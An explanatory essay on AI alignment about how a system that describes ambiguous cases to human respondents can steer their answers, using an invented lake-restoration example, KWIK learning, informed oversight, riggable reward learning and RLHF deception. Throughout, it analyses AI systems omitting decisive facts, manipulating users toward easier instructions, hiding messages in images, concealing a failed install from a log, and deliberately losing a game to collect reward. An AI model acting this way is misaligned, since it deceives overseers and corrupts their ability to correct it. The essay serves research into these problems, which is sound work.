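# How an AI system's description of an ambiguous case can steer the human answer it asks for

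## How a system comes to describe its own ambiguous cases

An AI system can learn a goal from examples instead of a written rule, but the examples usually fit more than one goal. As a safeguard, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend, have proposed that the system look for a case where the possible goals conflict and ask a person which one they meant. This is simplest when the person can look at the case directly, as with a photograph. Many cases are too large or too technical for that, so the person has to rely on a description, which is usually written by the same system that asks the question. What the system includes or leaves out can determine the person's answer.

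### Goals that fit the same examples

Learning a goal works much like learning to recognise cats. A programmer labels images "cat" or "not a cat" and adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) applies this method to goals. Instead of labelled images, the training set contains rated outcomes, meaning states of the world that the system could bring about. The system then acts to reach outcomes that the trained model rates highly. Suppose the training set contains happy people, rated high, and people suffering pointlessly, rated low. These ratings fit both "happy people are good" and "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are good" equally well. A system that learned the second rule might build animatronic dolls, because the training set included no dolls rated low.

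Each reading that fits all the examples is a candidate goal. An outcome that satisfies some candidate goals but not others, such as a hall full of smiling dolls, is an ambiguous case. A disambiguation query is a question to a person about such a case to find out which candidate goal they meant.

The stock illustration is a story about tanks. In the version in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. All the pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks from a cloudy one, and the network had learned to measure brightness. In Soares's version, the pictures show hidden tanks on a cloudy day and empty woods on a sunny one. The details vary because the event almost certainly never happened. *The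 Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects decades of versions, gives the story's probable origin as a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. In an email quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin says that someone at a meeting in Los Angeles presented a network that detected tanks, and that he stood up to point out that one picture was sunny and the other cloudy.

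The story is still useful as a parable. "Soviet tank" and "sunny picture" both fit every training example, and a learner that learns one of them has no way to detect the other.

One remedy is to keep every surviving candidate instead of choosing one. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) formalized this idea in *Knows What It Knows* (KWIK). In the simplest version, the learner starts with a finite set H of hypotheses and works out what each surviving hypothesis would output for each new input. If they all agree, it gives that output. If any two disagree, it outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know", receives the true answer, and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner can ask at most |H| − 1 questions.

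Li and colleagues use a bar to illustrate how eliminating hypotheses reduces the number of questions a learner needs to ask. One patron always starts a fight unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there. A learner that has to predict which groups will fight could memorise the result for every possible group, which for ten patrons means up to 1,024 questions. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner that eliminates hypotheses needs at most 89 questions. In the tank story it needs only one, because the two hypotheses give different answers for a bright picture of an American tank. When a person answers "American", the learner can eliminate the brightness hypothesis.

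The Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes two well-known weaknesses of the method. Efficient versions exist only for very simple sets of hypotheses. The guarantee of correct answers also holds only if the set contains the true hypothesis, which is a strong assumption for anything as intricate as a human goal.

Later work applies the idea to richer models, without the same guarantees. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several functions that all fit the labelled data, asks for labels on the few unlabelled items where they disagree most, and keeps the function that scores best. *REALITrees* (2026) aims for completeness by enumerating all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, rather than resampling the data to generate a varied committee of models. It then looks for cases where the enumerated models disagree.

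### When the respondent cannot look

In all of these schemes, the answer comes from outside the learner. The person who labels the bright picture sees the tank without relying on anything the learner outputs.

Now take an invented example. An operator tells a system to restore lakes to health and trains it on lakes that experts have labelled healthy or unhealthy. In every healthy lake the water was clear and the native species were thriving; in every unhealthy one the water was murky and the natives had gone. Two candidate goals survive, clear water and native species. The system then finds a plan for a new lake. It has simulated the plan over thousands of variables, such as nutrient flows, the light at each depth and the population of every species month by month. At the end of the simulation the water is clear, and species from elsewhere have replaced 51 of the lake's 63 native species.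 The candidate goals disagree about this outcome, so the system does what its designers hoped and asks. The respondent, a regional water official, cannot read the simulation. The official might get this:

> The plan ends the summer algal blooms and makes the water clear to the lake bed within four years. The lake then supports a stable community of 63 species, including native fish. Does this count as a healthy lake?

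Or this:

> The plan removes 51 of the lake's 63 native species and stocks the lake with species from elsewhere. The water becomes clearer. Does this count as a healthy lake?

Every statement in both texts is true of the simulation. The twelve surviving natives include some fish, and the newcomers happen to bring the total back to 63. An official who knows that the lake holds 63 species today will probably take the earlier text to mean that all of those species survive. Most officials would presumably answer yes to that text and no to the other.

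Under the elimination rule, one bad answer affects every later case. With two hypotheses, the learner asks only one question. A yes deletes "native species" and leaves a single hypothesis, so there can be no further disagreement and the learner never outputs ⊥ again. It applies the clear-water treatment to every later lake without notifying an official.

Asking more people may not correct for a slanted description. Li and colleagues handle noisy answers by averaging. Their learner needs about (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses to estimate, to within ε and with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a coin of unknown bias lands heads, or 185 tosses for an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Averaging works there because each toss is an unbiased sample of the probability being estimated. A slanted description shifts its readers' answers in the same direction, so averaging the answers of 185 officials who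 all read the cheerful text would give a good estimate of how officials respond to that text, with the slant still included.

In the Arbital entry *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, imagines a learner that probes the concept of a tank by showing its user random pixels at middling levels of brightness. The user has no idea what is going on and answers "not tanks" every time, so the learner only refines its theory of brightness. A better question would put the difference between the possible categories into words and ask which one the user meant. Yudkowsky adds that such questions are still queries to a user, so "all standard worries about user queries would apply". Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* names two of these worries, how to decide what to ask about and how to avoid manipulating the person who answers. Manipulation is a greater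 risk with the better question than with the pixels, because someone has to write the words.

### What the describer decides

The describer, meaning whoever writes the description, makes four separate choices. Any one of them can steer the answer even when the other three are faultless.

The system chooses which case to raise. Suppose the lake system had first asked about a milder plan that replaces 3 of the 63 species, and the official had readily approved it. If the candidate goal was "all native species survive", the approval rules it out, and the system carries out the plan that replaces 51 without asking, even though it described the milder plan perfectly. In KWIK learning the environment supplies the cases, but in active learning, the wider family of methods, the learner picks them. It may pick badly without any ulterior purpose. Soares imagines a system that spends a week asking about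 wind patterns and another about elevation, and asks whether happy-looking people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. *Reliable prediction* notes that a learner that seeks out the most ambiguous questions may end up asking weird ones instead of informative ones.

A system may also never raise the ambiguous case with a human. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, took a task about forecasting bicycle rentals, disguised the column that agents should predict, added a plausible decoy column, and removed the cues that told them apart. Google's Gemini 3 Flash added the two columns together and predicted the sum without asking which one was the target.

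The system then has to choose which facts to include, reducing a simulation with thousands of variables to a few sentences. In the lake example, the candidate goals differ only because of one number, 51. Leaving it out is an omission in the strict sense, because including it would have changed the answer.

Wording can influence even a reader who has all the facts. A text that lists every loss could still describe the change as "replaces 51 native species" or as "keeps the species count at 63 while renewing most of the community". Psychologists call the resulting shifts in people's answers framing effects.

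The system that describes a case may also write the answers a person can choose from. An official who can choose only between "go ahead now" and "go ahead after the spawning season" cannot register an objection to the plan. In program synthesis, *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that generates multiple-choice questions to find out which program a user wants when several would satisfy the request. Commercial agents do something similar. In the tool that Anthropic gives developers for this purpose, its model Claude writes one to four questions with two to four options each. The developer's application displays them and cannot add its own questions to that flow, but it can add a box for a free-text answer. The box mainly helps users who already suspect that something is missing.

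Such questions are common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When the agent stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches and another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. A programmer can often open the files and check what the agent reports, so a misleading description poses less risk here than in the lake example, but the risk grows as the work becomes more than anyone will read.

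### Three causes of a slanted description

The cheerful account of the lake could have come about in at least three ways, and the text alone would not reveal which.

Any short account of a large simulation leaves out nearly everything, and even a system with no stake in the answer will sometimes leave out the fact that mattered. The learner could reduce this risk by reporting the variables on which its candidate goals disagree. For the lake, its description would then include the 51 species. But this rule has the same weakness as KWIK learning. If the official cares most about whether nearby villages can go on eating the fish, and no candidate goal mentions food, the system will find no disagreement there and leave it out of the description. There is also no agreed neutral description against which to measure the slant. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up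 ontology)* argues that human goals are themselves under-determined and open to influence, and that nobody has found a principled line between informing people and manipulating them. That seems right for the hard cases, though an account of the lake that omits the 51 species falls short by almost any standard.

Training also pushes a system's descriptions toward whatever earns reward. The MIRI talk considers a system that writes stories and learns from a human's scores. Its literal objective is to write a story that the human is likely to score highly, which matches writing a good story only as long as the human can tell whether a story is good. The same argument applies to descriptions. If people reward answers and plans that please them, training strengthens whatever in the description came before the reward, including a tactful silence about species. This can happen even if the system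 has no view about lakes. The same gap between scoring well and being good produces what alignment researchers call the informed-oversight problem, which is how to give an overseer the information a system has that bears on the quality of its output. Rewarding clear explanations does not automatically close the gap. Arbital's entry on task-directed systems lists as an open problem how a system could explain things to its programmers without searching for whatever makes them respond as if it had explained well.

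Pursuit of an aim is the most speculative of the three and the most serious if it occurs. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that any system that depends on its users to achieve a goal has, by default, an incentive to influence them. Even a system that faithfully takes instructions, he argues, will forecast more success when the instructions are easier. Taylor and colleagues similarly argue that a system with a faulty objective has a reason to conceal the fault if it predicts that its programmers would repair it, since the repair would make its present objective less likely to be achieved. On this argument, a lake system that already leaned towards clear water would favour the cheerful text because a refusal would end the plan. Both arguments concern systems that plan around their users' reactions, and how far any existing system does so is an empirical question.

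Asking the same system to describe a plan that saves all 63 species but leaves the water murky would help separate the causes. If approval shaped its descriptions, it should make this plan sound attractive too, but if it is pursuing clear water, it should make the plan sound like a failure. Errors caused by compression alone should follow neither pattern, although compression has its own biases, such as towards facts that are easy to put in a sentence.

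### The experiment that is missing

To test this directly, researchers could train a learner on examples that fit two goals, let it find a case that separates them, and have it describe the case to people who cannot inspect it. They would vary the description, or the reward under which the system learned to write it. They would then compare these people's answers with those of people who could examine the case in full, and record which goal the learner ends up with. No published experiment of this kind has been found.

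Several studies come close to testing parts of how an AI system's description of an ambiguous case can steer the human answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) is a controlled experiment on clarifying questions from an AI assistant, but it varies whether the assistant asks, not how it describes the case. Two researchers also screened the questions beforehand, and each question came with two prepared options that spelled out a benefit and a downside. An unsupervised system might not take roughly that much care. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question put to human raters whose preferences would train a reward model. Candidate questions included "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to pull raters towards one theory of preference, and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to pull them towards a rival theory. This is deliberate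 steering by wording in reward learning, but researchers wrote the questions, and the raters could see the paths they were comparing.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests agents that ask for clarification on simulated users, who are told that they "know exactly" what they meant. The assumption is reasonable for an ambiguous search query, but it does not cover the water official, who may know exactly what a healthy lake is and still give the wrong answer because they don't know what the plan does to this lake.

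Each kind of evidence covers only part of the question. Arguments and formal models can show when a learner would gain by steering the answers it learns from, but they provide little evidence of how often real systems do it. Experiments on people measure how much wording and omission change an answer, mostly using texts that researchers wrote. One experiment that used AI summaries, *First Impressions* (2026), found that the summaries often swayed participants who had marked them as unhelpful. Experiments on AI systems show whether rewarding approval produces slanted text. Audits of ordinary AI summaries show what is left out without a staged contest over the answer, and trials of rival or independent describers provide evidence about remedies. Applying any of these results to the lake case requires assuming that people asked to settle a machine's goal, about a case they have never seen, react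 to a description much as the people in those studies did.

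## Why a system rewarded for approval leaves things out

Tactfully omitting the lake's lost species would be an instance of the informed-oversight problem, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. His setting involves a system that produces something and an overseer who grades it, with no ambiguous cases or queries. The same incentives apply when the system produces a description and the grade is an official's approval.

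### The agent, the overseer and the copied novel

An agent, A, produces an output y. An overseer, B, gives it a score B(y), and training adjusts A until its outputs score highly. B cares about U(y), how good the output is by B's own standards, but training depends only on the score. According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, this does no harm when B's score is an efficient estimate of U relative to A, which means roughly that A can't predict whether the score is too high or too low. If A can predict that B overrates a certain kind of output, it gains by producing that kind.

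A clever overseer can still fail to meet this condition, as Taylor and colleagues show with an example of plagiarism. Suppose A's task is to write original novels, and it copies an existing novel and rewords it by some simple scheme. A text search finds nothing, although anyone who compared the two books would notice the copying. B may be a far better reader and writer than A, but unlike A, it doesn't know which book to compare with the new one.

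Some gaps of this kind are easy to close. In one of Arbital's examples, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and shows B only part of the grid. B can solve the puzzle too, but if it has many solutions, B's will probably differ from A's, so B can't tell whether the part it sees belongs to any full solution. A can resolve this by showing the rest of the grid. In another example, A draws pictures of cats, and B wants pictures with no secret messages in them. A could encrypt a message and store it in the least significant bits of the image, where it would look like random noise to anyone without the key. Even if A has hidden nothing, it can't easily show this, because there is no short proof that a picture contains no message. A commenter on the Arbital entry distinguishes cases where a short argument can show that an output is good from cases where the only short arguments are ones that show it is bad.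 The difficulty is getting A to volunteer arguments that its own output is bad.

The lake system's description is like the cat pictures. "The plan removes 51 of the 63 native species" is a short argument against the plan, but the system loses approval by giving it. No similarly short proof can show that a description includes everything important.

An overseer that refused to approve anything it did not fully understand would approve no plan for the lake, since any plan for a whole lake has consequences that no official has traced. The overseer would also lose much of the benefit of a capable system, which comes partly from finding plans that work for reasons people have not yet worked out.

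### Paying for the explanation

Christiano considered paying A for the missing information. As William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (2017), describes the idea, A would choose an action together with an explanation, and training would maximise the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is about the action. With λ as the weight on informativeness, this is:

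reward = approval + λ × informativeness

This fails in the following example, which uses invented numbers. An original novel scores 0.7 for approval and only 0.1 for informativeness, because honest work leaves little surprising to report. If A copies a novel and conceals it, the novel scores 0.9 for approval, because the original author wrote well, and 0 for informativeness, because the explanation is empty. If A discloses the copying, approval falls to 0.2 and informativeness rises to 1.

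| Option | Approval | Informativeness | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 0.7 | Reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Plagiarism, concealed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Plagiarism, disclosed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

Concealed copying earns the most reward when λ is below 0.7, and disclosed copying earns the most when λ is above 0.7. Original work is never the best option, because it beats concealed copying only when λ is above 2 and disclosed copying only when λ is below about 0.56.

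If the original novel had earned 0.85 instead of 0.7, it would win for any λ between 0.5 and about 0.72. So a designer who knew all the scores could sometimes find a weight that works. But the designer would need to know what score concealed plagiarism earns, and measuring that requires a way to detect the plagiarism.

Saunders describes the same two failures without numbers. When a good explanation would lower the evaluation, A tends to choose either actions that can be explained well but are not necessarily good, or actions that look good, and then withholds the explanation for the latter.

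Suppose the system can propose a plan for the lake that keeps the native species, the clear-water plan with a cheerful description, or the clear-water plan with the losses stated. Suppose also that these options have the same scores as the original novel, the concealed copy and the disclosed copy, respectively. With a low λ, the system proposes the clear-water plan and omits the 51 species. The official says yes, and the learner deletes the goal the official actually had. With a high λ, the system proposes the same plan but reports the losses.

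The high-λ result is less bad for a query than for a novel, because a plagiarised novel is useless even if the plagiarism is disclosed, while a candid description of a bad plan does nearly what a disambiguation query is meant to do. The official refuses the plan, and the refusal shows the learner that native species matter. The drawback is that the system now does best by looking for cases with something shocking to disclose, which may not be the cases on which its candidate goals disagree. The official could therefore reject shocking plans for a year without settling what a healthy lake is.

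### What a report has to be able to contain

Taylor and colleagues propose that the AI system produce a report, separate from its action, to help the overseer evaluate that action. If the system writes a novel, for example, the report might list the literary works that the story refers to or copies from. They want the report to be as informative as possible, even when this prevents the action from scoring well. They leave open how to train a system to produce both a high-scoring action and an informative report.

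Taylor and colleagues also leave open what form the report should take. A list of literary works can expose plagiarism but not a hidden message. A designer who thinks of hidden messages can add a place for them, but the system may then commit a third offence that the designer didn't consider. They ask what range of possible reports would be open-ended enough to reveal all three.

Deciding what a report must cover is especially awkward for ambiguous cases. Imagine that the lake system has to fill in a form with entries for water clarity, algal blooms and number of species. The clear-water plan passes all three checks, since the number of species is still 63. The form has no entry for *which* species live in the lake because its designers never thought of replacing the natives. Their training examples failed to separate clear water from native species for the same reason. People who overlooked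 a distinction when they chose the examples will probably overlook it again when they design the form. A free-text report can include any fact, but the system chooses which ones. Rewarding the report separately, or having another model write it, would change who gains from an omission but wouldn't settle what the report must cover.

### Paying only for news

In Saunders's first remedy, the overseer evaluates the action before reading its explanation, but remembers all the explanations from earlier rounds. The overseer then rewards the explanation only for information the overseer could not have worked out already.

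With the same invented scores and λ = 0.5, the first time A copies a novel and confesses, it gets 0.9 for the novel and 0.5 for the confession, a total of 1.4. Keeping quiet would have earned it 0.9. Confessing now takes nothing off the novel's score, so any positive λ makes it worthwhile. The next time A does this, the overseer recognises the trick, scores the novel at 0.2 and gives no reward for the repeated explanation. Original work, which scores 0.7 or slightly more, is then the best choice. Each round is a separate training episode, so A has no incentive to withhold a confession now in order to keep copying later.

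The scheme works only if explanations generalise. If the overseer learns only that one novel was a copy of one book, A can move on to the next book in the library. The overseer has to learn something broader, such as how the rewording scheme works or what traces it leaves in A's computation. Saunders lists other weaknesses. Each type of explanation earns a high reward only once, which makes explaining harder to train. A may be able to carry out a trick for some time before it can explain it well, and nobody can detect the problem during that time. The scheme also does nothing about deceptive actions that A cannot explain in a general way.

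Disambiguation queries pose a further difficulty because the overseer approves the bad output once before learning the truth. This does little damage with a novel, but with the lake a single mistaken yes permanently deletes "native species". A designer could ask the official once before the explanation and again after it, reward the system according to the first answer, and let the learner use only the second. This would work only if officials were willing to reverse an answer they had just given, and if each new official learned what the previous ones had been told.

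### A small chance of decisive advice

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* instead uses Jeremy Bentham's principle that the less certain a punishment is, the larger it must be. The overseer receives a randomly chosen piece of advice before scoring. Nearly all the advice is useless, but some of it would expose a forbidden action. If the overseer catches such an action, the penalty is inversely proportional to the probability of catching it.

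Suppose the library holds a million books and the advice is one title drawn at random. If a novel is copied, the advice has a one-in-a-million chance of naming its source. With a penalty of 1,000,000, the expected reward for copying is almost exactly 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while the reward for original work is still 0.7. Original work therefore has the higher expected reward, even though the overseer hardly ever catches a copy.

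Saunders assumes that the set of possible advice always contains at least one item that would reveal the concealment, and that A correctly models how the modified reward works. The replies to *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* mostly dispute the second assumption. One commenter pointed out that if decisive advice is rarer than one in a billion, it will never turn up during training, and the resulting agent will be the same as if the scheme did not exist. A defender of the scheme answered that a sufficiently intelligent agent could calculate the expected penalty without experiencing it. The commenter replied that agents trained by reinforcement acquire whatever they care about through training, so the penalties have to appear during training. To estimate an action's expected reward to within ε, such an agent needs roughly as many examples as the variance of the reward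 divided by ε². In the million-book library the variance is about a million, so estimating the expected reward to within 0.1 takes about 100 million copied novels.

Showing the agent ready-made examples of punished plagiarism would take less work. But as the commenter observed, those examples fit two lessons equally well: that plagiarism gets punished, and that plagiarism by this exact method gets punished. The proposed solution therefore has the same problem of candidate goals that it was meant to solve.

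Uncertainty also distorts the agent's choices. Saunders imagines an agent, A, that worries about copying something by accident. It would rather analyse an obscure blog post than Shakespeare, because there are far more books about Shakespeare that it might unknowingly duplicate. Another commenter suggested that an agent expecting punishment anyway might plagiarise as blatantly as possible, since easily detected plagiarism carries a smaller penalty. The defender thought this failure tolerable because the overseer would at least notice it, and because doing nothing would always score better than obvious plagiarism.

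The lake suits this scheme better than the library does. Suppose the simulation has 5,000 variables, 51 of which track the native species that disappear, and the official sees one variable chosen at random next to the system's description. There is about a 1 in 98 chance that it shows a vanishing species. If seeing one is enough to make the official ask about the others, a penalty of 98 makes the cheerful description a losing choice, and the same accuracy takes about 10,000 queries instead of 100 million. That is still too many for a water office, though perhaps not for training on simulated lakes. A single variable can also mislead the official, since a good plan may include one bad month for a rare snail. Saunders describes a more extreme version of this danger, in which the advice could be any string of text and some strings would convince the overseer that every safe action is forbidden.

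Saunders also outlined an experiment small enough to run. In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, an agent releases data censored so that nobody should be able to predict a sensitive variable from it. The overseer sees the variable's true values for half of each batch and tries to predict the rest. The setting is very different from the novel and lake examples, but it defines "hiding something" in a way an experimenter can measure.

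### Easier instructions

In these cases, A gains from an omission because training rewards approval. Yudkowsky's argument about user manipulation applies even to a system that doesn't seek approval, as long as it has some aim that its users can help or hinder. For example, a system that aims to improve itself would by default also aim to keep its programmers from interfering. A closer match to the lake case is a system that expects more success if its users give it easier instructions.

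Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system succeeds 95% of the time when told to clear a lake's water and 60% of the time when told to preserve its native species. After reading the cheerful text, 90% of officials choose clear water. After reading the blunt text, 20% do. The system's overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 91.5%, with the cheerful text and 67% with the blunt one. A system that picks the description with the higher predicted chance of success will pick the cheerful text, even if it has no preference for clear water as such and would work faithfully on native species if told to.

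Yudkowsky's argument is brief, and it holds only "by default and unless otherwise averted". The system must not only predict how its descriptions will affect the instruction but also choose them partly on that basis, which many designs would not do. If an official fixes the instruction before the system plans, the system's descriptions can't change it. In a disambiguation query, however, the system writes the description before the instruction is settled, when its wording can still make the job easier. The argument is therefore more worrying for systems that ask what their users meant than for systems that simply take orders, provided that they plan across the whole exchange.

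### An overseer that knows what the agent knows

Christiano later concluded that the overseer would have to know everything the agent knows. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he tries to define this requirement, which he calls ascription universality, and describes his definition as preliminary.

The definition compares two sets of beliefs. The overseer answers questions, so its beliefs are the answers it gives. The agent can be any computation and may not answer honestly, so Christiano allows every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For example, one can infer what a chess program believes about a position by assuming it is trying to win. A program that outputs 1 for some number, but would have output 0 if the number were composite, can count as knowing that the number is prime.

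The overseer's beliefs, E₁, then have to *dominate* the agent's, E₂, in the eyes of some third party with beliefs E. For every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs, this means:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

An overseer dominates an agent's computation if a third party's best guess about X is what it expects the overseer to believe, whatever it learns about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs. For example, if the overseer estimates that 12 native species survive and the agent's computation implies 60, the third party should expect about 12. A family of overseers is universal if, for every computation, the overseer matched to it dominates it.

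Such an overseer would remove the incentive to write the cheerful text, because it would know about the 51 species if the agent did and could mark down a description that left them out. It would also address Yudkowsky's case, because the third party would not expect an attempt to trick the overseer to work.

It is doubtful that anyone can build one. Christiano lists several practical candidates, including debates in which the debaters train jointly with the agent, and judges that none is "plausibly universal without some additional mechanisms". He worries most about computations that work without anyone knowing why. His example is a forecasting program that chooses a large table of numbers to maximise a particular mathematical quantity under certain constraints, then reads its forecast from one corner of the table. There is an argument for why such a table should tend to contain accurate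 beliefs, but finding that argument may be much harder than finding the program, and a version people can follow may be much longer. Other successful programs may have no such argument behind them. Christiano hopes that a careful overseer could still learn from the program's track record that its numbers are trustworthy, and work out what they refer to. He calls this part of the discussion "pretty speculative".

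A commenter raised the more basic objection that inferring a system's beliefs from its outputs looks like inferring its preferences from them, which the commenter had earlier argued is impossible in general for agents that are not perfectly rational. On this view, an observer who attributes beliefs to such a system is partly making them up. Christiano's definition does not require picking the one true set of beliefs, because the overseer must do better than every reasonable attribution. But the definition then depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which he names as its largest source of informality.

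Universality also depends on which third party is judging. The overseer must know everything that party knows, so a system can be universal from its engineers' point of view but not from its users'. Christiano accepts this and compares it to any product whose makers believe it serves its users well. A water official would be relying on the engineers' belief that the overseer misses nothing.

The official needs less than full universality, since only the facts that bear on the answer matter. An overseer could safely miss the temperature of the lake bed in March if nobody's idea of a healthy lake depended on it. But which facts matter depends on the official's goal, and the system is asking because it does not know that goal yet.

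## Models of a system that can influence the answers it learns from

Yudkowsky's argument about easier instructions applies only to a system that can affect which goal it ends up with. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) identifies which ways of learning a goal let a system do this.

### Choosing which parent to ask

Their example is a child who asks one parent what career to aim for and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Success as a banker earns a reward of 10 and success as a doctor earns 1, because they assume banking is easier. If the child already knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", and wants the most reward, the child will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer and has in effect chosen a career by choosing whom to ask.

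The general definitions use the following notation. A history h is the full record of what the agent did and observed. A learning process ρ assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) after each history to each reward function R, which is a goal in numerical form. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An environment μ determines what the agent would observe, such as each parent's answer, and ξ is the agent's prior over environments.

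A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on the environment, so that the history is merely evidence about it. Formally, there must be a distribution η for which

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

A process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot shift the learned reward function on average. This means that the quantity

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and after any partial history. If it varies with π, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable.

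Which of these applies to the child depends on the parents. If they are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the answer is already settled whichever parent the child asks. If each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which one the child asked. If the child knows in advance how they disagree, the process is riggable.

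Unriggability alone is weak protection. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent will be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the rewards but not the sides. With or without the swap, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because it can then earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

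A riggable process can also lead an agent to do something that is worse by every goal it might learn. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career the child ends up with, the child still asks her, because the remaining 9 points (10 − 1) are more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor.

### Choosing which description to send

In the lake example, the system chooses a text instead of a parent. An official who approves the plan after the cheerful text and rejects it after the blunt one is like a pair of parents who disagree. In the invented figures used earlier, 90% of officials choose clear water after the cheerful text and 20% after the blunt one. With R_C for the clear-water goal and R_N for the native-species goal, the average reward function that the system learns is

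0.9 R_C + 0.1 R_N after the cheerful text, and 0.2 R_C + 0.8 R_N after the blunt text.

These differ, so the process is riggable. The calculation requires only that answers vary with the description, which they often do, regardless of whether the texts are true or the officials sincere. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, rewording the question was enough to change the reward function an algorithm learned, although the researchers did this to make the learned function more accurate.

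Suppose instead that the cheerful text won over some officials and put off just as many others. The averages would then match, and the process would be unriggable as long as the system had no information about the official it was writing to. Once it had a few of that official's earlier answers, it could predict which text would get a yes, and the process would be riggable again. A system that tailors its descriptions to each reader therefore needs a stricter test than one that sends everyone the same text.

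### Learning from an answer nobody gave

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain their proposed remedy. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't affect its goal. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own goal. The remedy is to tell the agent to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because what it writes isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

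To apply this to any learning process, a designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines the goal as the one the process would have produced under that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

They tested the remedy in a small simulated grid. The father stands one square from the agent's starting point and the mother two squares away in the other direction. Money lies just above the start and a stethoscope just below it, and every move costs 0.1. The standard agent weights the two careers equally until it reaches a parent, then adopts that parent's answer. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. Both agents learned by trial and error over 1,000 training runs for each setup. The scores below treat the mother's answer as the correct goal.

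| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent | What the standard agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | Walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, then takes the money |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | −0.1 | Takes the money without asking anyone |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 2.45 | Asks the father, who is nearer |

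In the middle row, the standard agent expects a score of 4.9, because half of the banker's reward counts until the agent asks. A lake system that averaged its candidate goals this way would go ahead with the clear-water plan instead of consulting an official it expected to refuse. A KWIK learner could not do this, because it must ask whenever its candidate goals disagree.

To apply the remedy to the lake, a designer could define the goal as the answer the official would give after reading the blunt text. Suppose 20% of officials would approve the plan after reading either text, 70% only after the cheerful one, and 10% after neither. Before asking, the system assigns a 20% probability to clear water being the goal. A yes to the cheerful text would raise that only to 20/90, or about 22%, whereas an answer to the blunt text would show whether clear water is the goal, so the system would have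 a reason to send the blunt text.

The remedy depends on the choice of default. The mother's answer is correct in the grid only because the experimenters made it so. With no agreed neutral description, any default text would have some slant, though at least the system would not have chosen it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Avoiding this means settling a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

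### The hidden error message

Partial information can cause problems even when an agent does not deliberately shape its own goal. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, and training pushes the system towards the kind they prefer. In the paper's model, the system observes everything that happens, but the person observes only part of it.

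In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on graphics chips. The person sees only a log. The outcome is worth 1 in total if the agent stops after the drivers, 11 if it also installs CUDA successfully, and −4 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can add code that keeps a failure out of the log, in which case the failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the person dislikes the concealment.

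A log with a hidden failure looks exactly like a log from an agent that stopped after the drivers. If the person thinks there is a probability p_H that such a log conceals a failure, they value it at 1 − p_H(5 + r). This beats the −4 of a visible failure whenever

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

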